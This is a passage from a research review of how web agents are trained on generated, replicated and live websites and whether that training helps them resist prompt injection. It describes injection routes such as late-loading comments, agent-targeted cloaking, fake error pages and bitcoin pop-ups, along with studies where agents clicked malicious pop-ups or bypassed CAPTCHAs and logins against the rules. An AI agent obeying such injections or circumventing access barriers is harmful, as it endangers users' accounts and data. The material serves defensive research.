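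| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per site | 12.4 | 3.3 |
| Defects per site that block a task | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Feasible tasks | 48.6% | 94.8% |
| Tasks that human testers completed | 36.9% | 91.4% |

Fixed rules alone raised the share of feasible tasks to only 53.2%. The 94.8% figure comes from the same search that guided the repairs, so it could overstate the method's success. When the researchers replayed a sample of 240 tasks themselves, they could complete 91.7% of them.

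Agents trained on the repaired sites also did better on other benchmarks than agents trained on the raw sites. Success rose from 12.4% to 18.6% on part of WebArena (a set of self-hosted websites), from 29.6% to 43.8% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and from 38.9% to 55.4% on MiniWoB++, an extension of MiniWoB. With repaired sites but a reward only at the end of the task, the scores were 14.7%, 37.2% and 48.5% respectively, so more than half of the gain on WebArena came with the step-by-step reward. None of these benchmarks uses live websites. The agent was a tiny network with under 10 million parameters that chose from a list of page elements, so the results may not hold for the language models that people use as web agents.

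### From websites to operating systems

*MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), also from Apple, extends Weblica's method to imitation phones and desktop computers. Coding agents wrote four basic operating systems in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and people checked them over several rounds. For each skill, a coding agent then copied one of the four and adapted it, for example by adding a checkout to a store app. Each copy belongs to an invented user with contacts, messages, email and photos. This produced 3,348 environments, which run in a browser without an emulator, and about 16,300 tasks.

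The next table shows how training on these environments affected Qwen3-VL-8B as released and a version the researchers had already fine-tuned on example runs. AndroidWorld uses an Android emulator, and OSWorld uses a virtual desktop. Many of the example runs came from these two systems.

| Model | Generated phones | AndroidWorld | Generated desktops | OSWorld | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
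| Original | 26.9% | 47.6% | 39.3% | 33.9% | 26.5% |
| Original + generated environments | 45.6% | 60.3% | 67.9% | 38.6% | 30.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 43.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuned + generated environments | 51.9% | 59.8% | 66.4% | 39.4% | 28.9% |

The original model improved on every test, including live websites, although it had trained only on imitation phones and desktops. The fine-tuned model improved on the generated systems but lost 4 points on AndroidWorld and 3 on OSWorld. This is a realism gap in task skill, and a developer who tested only on generated systems would have mistaken the change for an improvement. Its score also fell by about one point on Online-Mind2Web, which may be chance. The fine-tuned model had no real examples of iPhone apps, and its score on a test with those apps rose from 12.8% to 22.3%. Generated environments therefore seem most useful where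 a model has not practiced on real systems.

### Scores on live websites

Online-Mind2Web is the one live test that these studies share, apart from *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, which used none.

| Agent | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InfiniteWeb* | 600 tasks on generated sites | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| *Weblica* (8B) | Example runs, then generated sites | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| *MintAct* web specialist | Weblica's generated sites | 30.0% | 39.8% |
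| *MintAct* (8B) | Full training for phone, desktop, web and tool use | 26.5% | 39.1% |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the set-ups differ. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 23.0% in *InfiniteWeb* before training, but 31.3% in *Weblica* with a limit of 100 steps.

The third row gives the clearest measure of what generated sites add. In the second row, the agent first learned from 51,700 successful example runs on tasks drawn from real websites, so some of its gain may come from those runs. The specialist in *MintAct* had already learned from example runs when its "before" score was measured, so its gain of 9.8 points came from reinforcement learning on the generated sites.

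Training raised the *Weblica* agent's average score on three live-site benchmarks (Online-Mind2Web, DeepShop and WebTailBench) from 24.8% to 35.6%. MolmoWeb-8B, an open-weight agent that learned partly from human demonstrations, averaged 42.4%, though with at least 100 steps per task instead of 30. On generated sites that it had not seen in training, the Weblica agent improved by 13.7 points, from 56.9% to 70.6%. Its gain on live sites was 10.8 points, so most of the improvement carried over. The agent still scores only half as high on live sites as on generated ones, but the gap was nearly as large before training, which suggests that the live tasks are simply harder.

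### What this implies for resistance to injections

All these experiments measured task skill; the researchers planted no injections and measured no attack success rates. Other learned behaviour carried over from generated sites, so resistance to injection plausibly could too. But it may carry over less well, because attackers keep changing their wording, whereas a dropdown menu works much the same way on every site and nobody redesigns it to defeat the agent.

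Training for skill alone might even reduce resistance to injection. On a site without injections, the instructions on the page are harmless and following them usually helps to finish the task, so training rewards an agent for trusting what it reads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that their trained agent kept trying when a first attempt failed, and finished procedures it had previously abandoned halfway. An agent with these habits would be more likely to finish an attacker's task once it had started. In *WASP*, OpenAI's o1 completed far fewer of the attackers' tasks than it started, and better task skill could narrow that difference. Nobody has tested this on agents trained on generated sites.

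Generated sites would suit such a test better than templated pages. GPT-5 has already written injected pages to train a guard model, WebAgentGuard, but a full site could also include the account page that the camping-stove example needs.

The attacker's route would also have to work, and current methods do not ensure this. *InfiniteWeb* deliberately tests only the functions that its tasks need, and the repair method in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* searches for a working route only for the user's tasks. An injection leads the agent away from those routes. If the attacker tells the agent to change an address but the save button is broken, an agent that obeys leaves the address unchanged, and the check records it as having resisted. A developer could prevent this by giving the verifier the attacker's goal as another task that must be feasible.

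## Copies of real websites

A developer can train an agent on a copy of a real website and then test it on the original, which isn't possible with an invented site because it has no original. Researchers have run such tests to measure how well agents complete tasks.

A replica has its own data and state, so it responds to whatever the agent does. The cached pages in *Weblica* respond only when the agent stays close to a recorded session. The guard model WARD uses simulated platforms along with captured pages, which do not respond at all.

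### Three ways to make a copy

The most faithful way to copy a website is to run the same software. WebArena consists of five self-hosted websites with 812 tasks, and its code-hosting site is a working installation of GitLab, which anyone can download. Agents use the same menus and forms they would find on a company's own GitLab server. This method requires publicly available software, and Reddit keeps its current code private. WebArena's forum therefore runs Postmill, an open-source program with similar functions, which the developers loaded with posts from Reddit.

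WASP plants its injections in this forum and in the GitLab copy. Both sites are fully functional, so an agent that obeys an attack can carry it out and won't appear safe merely because a button is broken. However, the test is narrow. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) counts two websites in WASP and classes its attacks as fixed, because they are not revised based on how an agent responds.

Most companies keep their sites' software private, so researchers have to imitate it. For *REAL*, Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) built replicas of 11 commercial sites, including Amazon, Gmail and Airbnb, with names like Omnizon and GoMail, and wrote 112 tasks for them. They fixed every price, message and date so each run starts from the same state. The agent starts out logged in and never encounters a CAPTCHA or a bot detector. Researchers can also set conditions that they couldn't get on demand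 from a live site, such as a longer delay or a ride-hailing service that fails to find a driver.

Garg and colleagues host the copies themselves, partly because WebArena requires users to run their own servers. They also object that some WebArena tasks are vague and that agents can exploit shortcuts in WebArena that real sites do not offer.

The third method is to have a language model rebuild the site, which makes it practical to copy a hundred sites instead of 11.

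### From a real site to checkable tasks

VeriEnv, the system in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, works from screenshots and never sees the original's code. A coding agent based on GPT-5.2 carries out these steps for each site:

1. It writes a detailed description of the site in the screenshots, then the code for the pages and for the server behind them.
2. It creates a database, fills it with invented products, listings or articles, and writes scripts that start the site and restore the database to its first state.
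3. It writes a Python library that gives other programs direct access to the site's functions and data. The web agent in training cannot use this library.
4. It opens the site in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, lists the faults and repairs them.
5. It writes about 50 tasks, each with a short program that uses the library to confirm that the task is possible and to find the correct answer.

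On a copy of an apartment-listing site, for example, one task is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum monthly price of the first one. The checking program calls the library's search function with the same city and sort order and stores the name and price of the first result. The web agent has to find these values by using the pages, and its answer passes if it contains them. The researchers then fine-tune the web agent only on its own successful runs.

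Building a site takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, including debugging and task generation. Of 136 candidate sites, 39 failed, often because the coding agent left out a start-up script or produced no usable tasks. Training used the other 97.

Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 sites and tasks. Functions such as login and search worked in 90% of cases, and 90% of the tasks were possible, but the checking program was right for only 76%. The researchers trace most of these errors to database resets that filled the site with different random values, so the stored answers no longer matched. Rerunning the checking programs fixes this.

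Some checks also look too lenient. One task asks how many cats an adoption site lists, and the check requires only that the answer contain "2", so an agent that answered 12 would apparently pass. A check on the answer alone would also pass an agent that reported the right rent and then followed an instruction in a comment to change the account's contact address.

### Results on unseen sites

The researchers tested two small models and excluded from training any website that overlapped with the test sites. WebArena-Lite is a shorter version of WebArena, so it measures transfer from one set of copies to another. Online-Mind2Web uses live websites, but the researchers dropped 80 of its 300 tasks because some sites block agents.

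| Model | WebArena-Lite, before | After | Online-Mind2Web, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 24.5% |

After training on VeriEnv's tasks, Qwen completed 16 more of the 220 tasks on the live sites, and Llama completed 29 more. Llama gained almost as much (12.7 points) from training on the Agent Data Protocol, an existing collection of web-agent data. The researchers attribute this to overlap between that collection and the test. The same collection lowered Qwen's score by 1.8 points.

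Scores on both tests generally rose with the number of training sites over the range tested. Each added site also brought its own tasks and successful runs, so the improvement could have come from the variety of sites or the amount of data. Separating the two effects would require spreading a fixed number of runs over increasing numbers of sites.

### Training on a copy and testing on the original

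Comparing a score on replicas with a score on an unrelated live test does not show how much skill carries over. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent completed 7% of the tasks in *REAL*, which uses replicas. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Operator, the product built on that model, scored 58% on the live test Online-Mind2Web. The tasks and the software around the model were different, so the gap does not mean that live sites are easier. A useful comparison needs replicas and live versions of the same sites, which Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft used in another test.

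The website replicas used to train Microsoft's Fara1.5 agents start from recordings of people using the real site. GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, turns the recordings into a specification and then into a website with its own server and database. The first version typically has missing cases and buttons that do nothing, which take about three to five rounds of human review to fix. The six replicas made this way cover services such as email, calendars and streaming, and runs on them supplied about an eighth of the agents' training data.

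For the transfer test, the researchers randomly chose four of the 15 live websites in WebVoyager and built a replica of each. An agent based on GPT-5.4 carried out tasks on the replicas, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on its runs. As a control, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B on only a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so that it could operate the browser software. Both models then attempted WebVoyager's tasks on the four live sites. The last column shows Fara1.5-9B, which was trained on the full data mix. The task counts are inferred from the published percentages.

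| Live site | Tasks | Control | Control + replicas | Fara1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 40 | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 32 | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 37 | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 41 | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| Combined | 150 | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

Training on the replicas raised the combined score by 10 points, about three fifths of the distance between the control and Fara1.5-9B. In tasks, the gain is 2 on Allrecipes, 4 on Apple, 5 on Hugging Face and 4 on GitHub. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

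√(0.734 × 0.266 / 150 + 0.834 × 0.166 / 150) ≈ 0.047

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 19 points. Both models attempted the same tasks, which probably narrows the interval, but calculating it properly would require the result of each task. The scores of the first two models also fit a single run each, and live sites vary from one run to the next. All four sites improved, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain and no single site's result means much.

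The control shows that the gain did not come only from learning the browser software. Extra training in general may still have helped, because the second model trained on everything the control did plus the replica runs. A third model, trained on the same number of extra runs but on replicas of other sites, would show how much of the gain came from copying these four.

Choosing the sites at random prevents the researchers from selecting the ones they had copied best. However, WebVoyager's sites are famous, so the base model was probably trained on a lot of text about them. WebVoyager's tasks also mostly involve looking things up without an account. The researchers want replicas mainly for tasks that require a login or an irreversible action, and this test provides little evidence about those. It also does not measure the realism gap, because the results do not include the models' scores on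 the four replicas.

Awadallah and colleagues also report that Fara-7B, an earlier agent trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of new tasks on the six main replicas, compared with 71.8% for Fara1.5-9B. This gap may not reflect poor transfer from the open web to replicas, because Microsoft had trained Fara-7B to stop before any irreversible step, such as submitting a form. It would therefore fail many email and calendar tasks however realistic the replicas were.

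### Training on the live sites themselves

Developers can also train agents on real websites instead of copies. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, assembled 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 real websites by merging ten existing collections and splitting many of the harder tasks into easier ones. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o grading each run against a list of required facts. The model's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website that was absent from training. The 42.9% is the highest score the model reached on the test set at any point in training, so a fresh test might give a slightly lower one.

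Variety helped here too. Removing half of the subject areas from training, with the other settings unchanged, lowered the best score from 34.5% to 31.0%. The remaining tasks still far outnumbered the runs, so the model was not repeating a smaller set.

In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 203,238 runs, each on a different website. They took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran up to 300 browsers at once. For each page, one agent proposed a task and another attempted it. Filters then removed about 70% of the recorded steps. Training on 200,000 of the remaining steps (about 20,000 runs, by the paper's count) raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on Online-Mind2Web from 25.7% to 33.3% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 29.3% to 38.0%.

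The smaller model's gain of 7.7 points is close to the 7.3 points that Qwen3-4B gained from VeriEnv's 97 copied sites. The base models and task lists differ, so this comparison does not show which method is better. Still, it gives no sign that training on thousands of live sites improves task skill much more than training on a hundred copies. The comparison of generated sites with cached real pages in *Weblica* suggests a similar conclusion.

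Agents trained on live sites see real pages but can take few actions with real consequences. Tang and colleagues exclude tasks that require registration, login or payment. When Awadallah and colleagues collect data on live sites, a language model stops any run in which the agent asks its simulated user a question that would lead to opening an account, paying, sending a message or posting in public. These precautions protect the sites, but they also prevent the agent from learning to refuse many of the actions an attacker would want, such as changing the contact address on its account.

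A crawl of 200,000 websites may well include some real prompt injections, and the filters in *BrowserForge* could let harmful runs through. The model that judges success receives only the task and the last three screenshots. If an agent followed an injected instruction halfway through and then finished the user's task, its run could pass and become a training example.

Replicas allow a stricter check. For tasks that change data, Awadallah and colleagues save the database before and after each run, and a program lists every row that differs. A language model then checks that the intended change took place and nothing else changed. This should catch a changed contact address even if the developer had not anticipated the attack. It would not catch an agent that only reads private data and repeats it in its answer.

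### What each approach costs and rules out

| Approach | Main cost | What it rules out or makes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting open-source software (WebArena) | Servers for each user | Sites with private software |
| Rebuilding by hand (Garg and colleagues) | Developers' time for every site | Covering hundreds of sites |
| Rebuilding by model (VeriEnv) | $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site | Payments; sites built around video or documents |
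| Rebuilding by model with human review (Awadallah and colleagues) | Recorded sessions and several rounds of review | Covering hundreds of sites |
| Training on live sites (Bai and colleagues, Tang and colleagues) | Computing power; many failed runs | Resets, logins, purchases, and sites that block agents |

Training on live websites doesn't require building copies, but it is not cheap. Bai and colleagues used 24 high-end GPUs and 128 processor cores to collect 1,800 runs in half an hour. Awadallah and colleagues put the cost of their earlier live-site pipeline at about $1 per task. A VeriEnv site with 50 reusable tasks costs $3.60, which looks inexpensive by comparison, but that excludes the cost of running the agent on those tasks.

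Bai and colleagues found that the share of runs blocked by websites grew as training went on, and they kept a growing list of sites to avoid. Before they began, Tang and colleagues removed sites that their machines could not reach, but 9 of 100 sampled test runs by their trained agent still ended at an access barrier such as a CAPTCHA. A replica never blocks its owner's agent, but copying a site can raise intellectual property problems or breach the site's terms of service. The VeriEnv paper recommends copying only sites whose owners have given permission.

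### What a copy leaves out

Awadallah and colleagues list layout, advertising, delays and changing content among the differences between their replicas and the live sites. VeriEnv's copies run without access to the outside network, so they cannot load the advertising and tracking scripts that commercial pages fetch from other companies. The copies therefore omit one route of attack, since an attacker can pay for an advertisement that puts text in front of an agent.

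Replicas also lack real accounts. *REAL* starts the agent in a prepared account that belongs to no real person. *LivePI* (2026), a test of injections against agents with real tools, points out that a simulation can record an unsafe email attempt but may not capture the account's contacts, attachments and permissions, or whether the email would arrive. A replica may therefore lack the data needed for an attack that depends on the contents of a particular person's inbox.

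A real site can also change its menus the day after a developer copies it, and the copy stays out of date until somebody rebuilds it. VeriEnv's screenshots come from Mind2Web, a dataset published in 2023, and one task on VeriEnv's copy of Coursera concerns "Coursera Conference 2023".

For teaching agents to resist injections, the most important thing these copies lack is the unplanned text that millions of users write. On VeriEnv's copy of Discogs, a music database, a trending release is titled "Open-architected maximized Local Area Network". On its copy of the recipe site Epicurious, a gluten-free cinnamon crumb cake is classified as Korean cuisine. Such filler does no harm when the task is to find a title or sort a list. But if a developer planted a coherent request among strings like these, an agent could learn to spot the injection because it is the only text that makes sense. That cue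 would not help on a live forum, where nearly every comment makes sense and many ask the reader to do something.

WebArena's forum is better in this respect because its posts come from real users. But they are a fixed set from one period, so they contain none of the scams, jokes and site-specific habits that appeared later. A developer could load real comments into rebuilt sites if privacy and copyright rules allow it.

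VeriEnv argues that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots, if the copy reproduces the site's functions. Results on live sites give this some support for task skill. But resistance to injection depends less on those functions than on telling a stranger's instructions from legitimate text, and text is the part of a site that rebuilt copies imitate worst.

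### How a transfer test could include injections

None of the transfer tests described here included injections, on either replicas or live sites. Awadallah and colleagues separately tested Fara1.5 on prompts that try to lead the agent into harmful actions. They report that it "remains robust", but they give no attack success rate and did not compare replicas with live sites.

One VeriEnv experiment offers a safe design for such a test. The researchers rebuilt sites from WebArena, trained agents only on the rebuilt versions, and treated the originals as stand-ins for real services. The agents got better at their tasks over successive rounds of training, with the largest gains on the shop and the content-management site. A developer could do the same with WebArena's forum and GitLab, plant injections in the rebuilt versions during training, and then run WASP on the originals. An agent trained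 on the same rebuilt sites without injections would serve as the control.

Such a test would measure how well an agent still resists prompt injection when real posts and real software replace invented text and rebuilt code. It would leave out advertising, real accounts and attackers who adapt, so good results would not guarantee resistance on the live web. But if an agent lost its resistance when moved from one copy of a forum to another, there would be little reason to expect it to resist attacks on a live forum.

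## Scripts, clutter, pop-ups, logins and layout drift

Live pages have five features that training pages tend to lack. Scripts keep changing the page after it loads, clutter surrounds the useful text, pop-ups interrupt the task, logins protect private data, and layouts drift as owners redesign their sites. An agent that learned to resist injections on pages without these features might resist less well on pages that have them. Most experiments on these features measured only task success, with no attacker present.

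Two of these experiments cover several features at once. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated ten websites with 149 tasks and made six altered versions of each site. Eight multimodal models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted every task on every version. The table gives the average share of checkpoints (intermediate and final steps of a task) that the models passed.

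| Version | What changes | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Code noise | Split-up text, hidden and decoy elements | 50% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail with 35% probability | 46% |
| Distorted layout | Text size, rotation and position | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Dialogs interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double clicks, announced | Some single clicks become double clicks, and the page explains this | 31% |
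| Double clicks, unannounced | The same, without the explanation | 26% |

Computer science students passed every checkpoint in all seven versions.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added 42 kinds of noise to saved websites and Android apps and tested seven agents, six of them running on GPT-5.5. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Noise lowered every agent's success rate, by 14% to 79% relative to its score without noise. Changes in timing lowered success the most (a 35% relative loss) and changes in appearance the least (16%).

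Both experiments added noise to artificial pages, so they measure how sensitive agents are to particular disturbances but not how often those disturbances occur on live sites.

### Scripts

When a browser opens a page, it receives the HTML and then runs its scripts. Over the next few seconds, these can fetch comments, prices and advertisements and insert them into the page. Scripts can also tailor content to the visitor or change the page when someone scrolls or clicks. A guard model may therefore check a different version of the page from the one the agent acts on.

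For example, a guard might read a forum thread as soon as it loads and find nothing wrong. Two seconds later, a script adds the newest comments, one of which contains an injection. The guard misses it unless it checks every new view. On a fixed training page the injection is there from the start, so neither the guard nor the agent practises rechecking a page that looked harmless at first. This could plausibly reduce resistance to injection, but neither *StressWeb* nor *RealGUINoise* planted late-loading injections to test it.

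Some attacks that depend on timing need no planted instruction at all. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes three changes that can happen between the moment an agent checks a page and the moment it acts:

- The layout changes, so a click meant for one button lands on another.
- A value changes, so the agent buys something that was within the user's budget when it looked but no longer is.
- Something expires, such as a one-time code.

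An agent that refuses every injected instruction could still fall for the first two, because it is following its own user's request using an outdated view of the page. Training it on injected text would probably not help. Rereading the page just before a risky click would at least give the attacker less time to act.

Scripts also let a site show different visitors different pages. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains how a site can identify a browser by its "fingerprint", a combination of details such as installed fonts, screen resolution and language. Serving some visitors different content to deceive them is called cloaking. An attacker could show an injection only to agents, and a clean page to the crawler that collects a developer's training data. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measured how sites react when a visitor identifies itself as an AI agent, after allowing for ordinary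 variation between visits. Sites that treated agents differently mostly blocked them and rarely changed the content. Cloaked injections therefore seem uncommon so far, but an ordinary crawler would miss the ones that exist.

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, measured how slow scripts affect task success by putting a proxy between the agent and the website, which let them delay or replace what the site sent without changing its code. They tested GPT-4o agents on WebArena, on the replicas in *REAL* and on the live sites in WebVoyager. Delaying some scripts by ten seconds hurt performance on the replicas but made almost no difference on the live sites. The researchers explain that a live page loads many scripts, so delaying a few matters little, whereas a replica may depend on each one. The agents on the live sites also used different browser software, which tolerated longer delays.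 Either way, adding the same delay to a replica does not reproduce its effect on a live site.

Network errors did far more harm. On the live sites, an error page cut task success from 42% to 2%, and telling the agent in its prompt to refresh the page restored it to 41%. The same advice raised success on WebArena only from 3.7% to 7.1%, compared with 12.4% without errors, and did not help on the *REAL* replicas. An attacker could fake an error page with a "reload" link that leads elsewhere. An agent that has learned to recover from errors might follow the link, but Kara and colleagues did not test fake errors.

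### Clutter

Clutter includes advertisements, recommendations, long comment threads and code unrelated to the task. It lengthens the page, and a language model can read only a limited amount at once. The software around the agent may therefore cut the page off, split it into pieces or pass on only the elements it classifies as useful.

Truncating long pages can make an attack fail or help it succeed. If the software drops the end of a long thread, an injection there never reaches the agent, but a test still counts the agent as having resisted. If the guard reads only the beginning of the page and the agent later scrolls to the end, the injection reaches the agent unchecked. Short training pages avoid both cases. The injection also makes up a larger share of the text on a short page, which may make it easier to notice. The experiments described here did not test these mechanisms. The nearest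 test for guards is BrowseSafe's distractor experiment, which had too few clean pages to be conclusive.

The measured effects on task success are moderate. In *StressWeb*, noise in the code lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points. *WebForge* grades its 934 tasks partly by how densely their pages pack information. Gemini 3 Pro solved 85% of tasks on the sparsest pages and 53% on the densest. But tasks on dense pages also tend to need more steps and reasoning, so density alone does not explain the drop.

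Noise can also make agents act unsafely when nobody is attacking them. For each task, Wu and colleagues listed unsafe actions and had GPT-5.5 check whether the agent took any. All seven agents became less safe with noise. Anthropic's computer-use agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of noisy ones. For one of the two phone agents, the rate fell from 100% to 54.3%.

These results don't measure resistance to prompt injection, because no page contained an instruction from an attacker, but they come closer than task success does. The researchers call the noise non-adversarial, although it includes fake search bars and misleading video thumbnails meant to attract clicks. The published safety scores combine all kinds of noise, so part of the fall may come from these lures and part from ordinary clutter. An agent that clicks a fake search bar by mistake may still refuse to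 follow an attacker's instruction to change an account's address.

There is better evidence that the software between the page and the model affects resistance to injection. *WebTrap Park* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a security test whose pages run in isolated containers rather than on public websites. It combined several models with several agent frameworks, the programs that prepare the page for the model and carry out its actions. The table shows the attack success rate for injections.

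| Framework | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 21% | 41% | 34% |
| Skyvern | 29% | 28% | 55% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | not tested | 33% | 50% |
| Browser Use, text only | 29% | 48% | not tested |

Skyvern had the lowest rate with Claude Sonnet 4 and the highest with o3, so no framework was safest for every model. The frameworks differ in many ways besides how they shorten a page, and one that often fails to operate the page will also look safe. But given this variation, results from testing clutter with one framework may not apply to another that uses the same model.

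### Pop-ups

A pop-up is a dialog or banner that appears over the page. Some are advertisements, but others are cookie consent requests, session timeout warnings or purchase confirmations. An agent often has to respond to these before it can continue, so training it to ignore all pop-ups would prevent some attacks but also make it fail at some ordinary tasks.

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), an early study, showed that agents handled malicious pop-ups badly. It tested five models on 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. Each pop-up had a short phrase to attract attention, an instruction to click at a given position, and a banner such as "OK". For agents that also read text descriptions of images, the pop-up included a description repeating the message. By default, the phrase summarised the user's request, such as "UPDATE USERNAME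 TO THOMAS", so the pop-up looked like part of the task.

On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which it appeared. The researchers ignored these clicks and let the task continue, so they had no consequences. The next table shows the rate for different pop-ups and prompts. The desktop agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo and the web agent on GPT-4o. "Labelled" means the agent received a text outline and screenshots with numbered elements.

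| Condition | Desktop, plain screenshots | Desktop, labelled | Web, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default pop-up | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Prompt says to ignore pop-ups | 95.9% | 93.4% | 60.3% |
| Prompt says to ignore pop-ups and instructions to click | 52.0% | 72.3% | 60.2% |
| Virus alert instead of the user's request | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the user's request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
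| Blank pop-up | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The blank pop-ups serve as a control. Agents rarely clicked them, so the text in the attack pop-ups caused most of the clicks. The blank pop-ups still reduced success on the web tasks from 63.9% to 52.8%. A developer who measured only task success could mistake this drop for the effect of an attack.

Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. The researchers suspect the models could not tell a pop-up from the rest of the screen. The longer warning helped the desktop agents somewhat, but they note that it might also make an agent ignore useful instructions.

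The default attack assumes that the attacker knows what the user asked for, which a stranger buying an advertisement usually would not. When a language model had to guess the request from the screen, the web agent clicked in only 8% of steps. The 86% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary advertiser could achieve. But low click rates per step add up over a task. With the warning repeated at every step, the agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of desktop tasks. Removing the words "Please click" from the pop-up raised this to 44%, although the agent clicked in only 10.4% of steps.

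Later results suggest that agents handle harmless pop-ups much better than malicious ones. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually managed dialogs with a close button. The researchers then added a pop-up to the *REAL* replicas offering free bitcoin, with a large green "accept" button that led to another site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL, the most cautious of the three models, clicked it in 97. Some agents continued the task on the wrong site, where one searched for a laptop.

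The correct response in this test was to report at once that the task was impossible, so the pop-up seems to have offered no safe way to close it. The test therefore partly measures whether an agent will give up. An agent might click "accept" less often on a live shop if it could close the offer. The models are also old, so the click rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

*WebTrap Park* includes a broader category of deceptive pages, which use urgency, rewards or a trusted organisation's name to get agents to download files, grant permissions or give personal details. These attacks succeeded 26% to 68% of the time, depending on the combination of framework and model. The published scores do not separate pop-ups from other deceptive designs.

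Other recent work studies pop-ups that don't come from an attacker. In *StressWeb*, pop-ups lowered the checkpoint pass rate by 11 percentage points. *AgentHijack* (2026), a test of desktop agents, found that pop-ups led the open-weight agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B to make unnecessary clicks, which a modified agent avoided. In *RealGUINoise*, a very small close button was among the disturbances that most changed the steps agents took, even when they reached their goal.

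*WebForge* adds such disturbances while it generates a site. One of its four AI agents writes the pages, and another inspects them against a list of rules and inserts pop-up advertisements, cookie dialogs and network delays. A final agent runs the intended solution in a browser to confirm that the task is still possible. The disturbances make the pages more realistic, but the published results don't compare the same tasks with and without them, so their effect on agents is unknown.

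If every pop-up on such sites is harmless and blocks the task, training could teach the agent to click whichever button removes it, since that is the quickest way to earn a reward. The bitcoin pop-up exploits this habit. A developer could avoid this by training on similar-looking dialogs with different purposes, such as a real cookie banner and a fake one that asks for a password. The developer would then measure both how many malicious dialogs the agent obeyed and how many necessary ones it answered correctly.

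### Logins, CAPTCHAs and blocked agents

Much of the harm an injection can do requires access to an account. An agent that reads public news pages has little to leak, but one logged in to its user's email can forward contracts, reset passwords and write to colleagues. Replicas lack real accounts, so a developer who creates a fake inbox also has to invent its history and contacts.

Training without real accounts could weaken resistance to injection because legitimate requests are more common on private pages. A user may ask an agent to "do what Anna asks in her last email", which means following instructions somebody else wrote. The agent has to judge whether the request fits what the user wanted and what Anna would normally ask, whereas on a forum it might treat every request as an attack. An invented inbox with ten unrelated messages offers little practice in making that judgment. This explanation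 is plausible, but testing it properly would require realistic accounts.

Self-hosted replicas include logins. *SynthAgent* notes that many WebArena tasks require authentication and therefore involve more complex operations than those on the live sites in Online-Mind2Web. *WebForge* can imitate a simple login in the browser, but its sites have no server, so they cannot reproduce several users editing the same document or data that persists across sessions. Only 13 of *WebForge*'s 934 tasks involve an irreversible action without an obvious warning, such as permanently deleting an account.

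*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* reports that live sites also put up barriers against agents, even honest ones that declare themselves but cannot prove their identity. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when they cannot open a page they need because of barriers such as logins, CAPTCHAs, paywalls, bot blocking or deletion. The agent may use a legitimate copy, such as an archived version, or ask the user to log in. It must not solve a CAPTCHA on the user's behalf, disguise its identity or use leaked passwords, although the prompt doesn't mention these rules.

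The researchers built a sandbox of 161 invented hosts with 225 requests. Each request came in three versions: no barrier, a barrier with a legitimate alternative, and a barrier with no acceptable alternative. Across 13 models, average success was 89.4% without barriers and 43.7% with them. Agents often accepted look-alike pages that matched the title or topic of the blocked page.

A blocked agent looks for another way to finish its task, and an attacker could exploit this by planting a message that offers one, such as a "mirror" of the document or a page for re-entering the user's password. An agent that trains only on accessible pages never has to refuse such an offer during training. Liu and colleagues did not plant injections, so their results show only that agents are poor at judging alternatives.

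The researchers also ran 180 tasks on recorded responses from real websites. The models broke the access rules in 17.7% of runs on the recorded pages, against 11.0% in the synthetic sandbox, and 12 of the 13 models broke them more often there than in the sandbox. The researchers conclude that real barriers make models far more likely to attempt a forbidden bypass.

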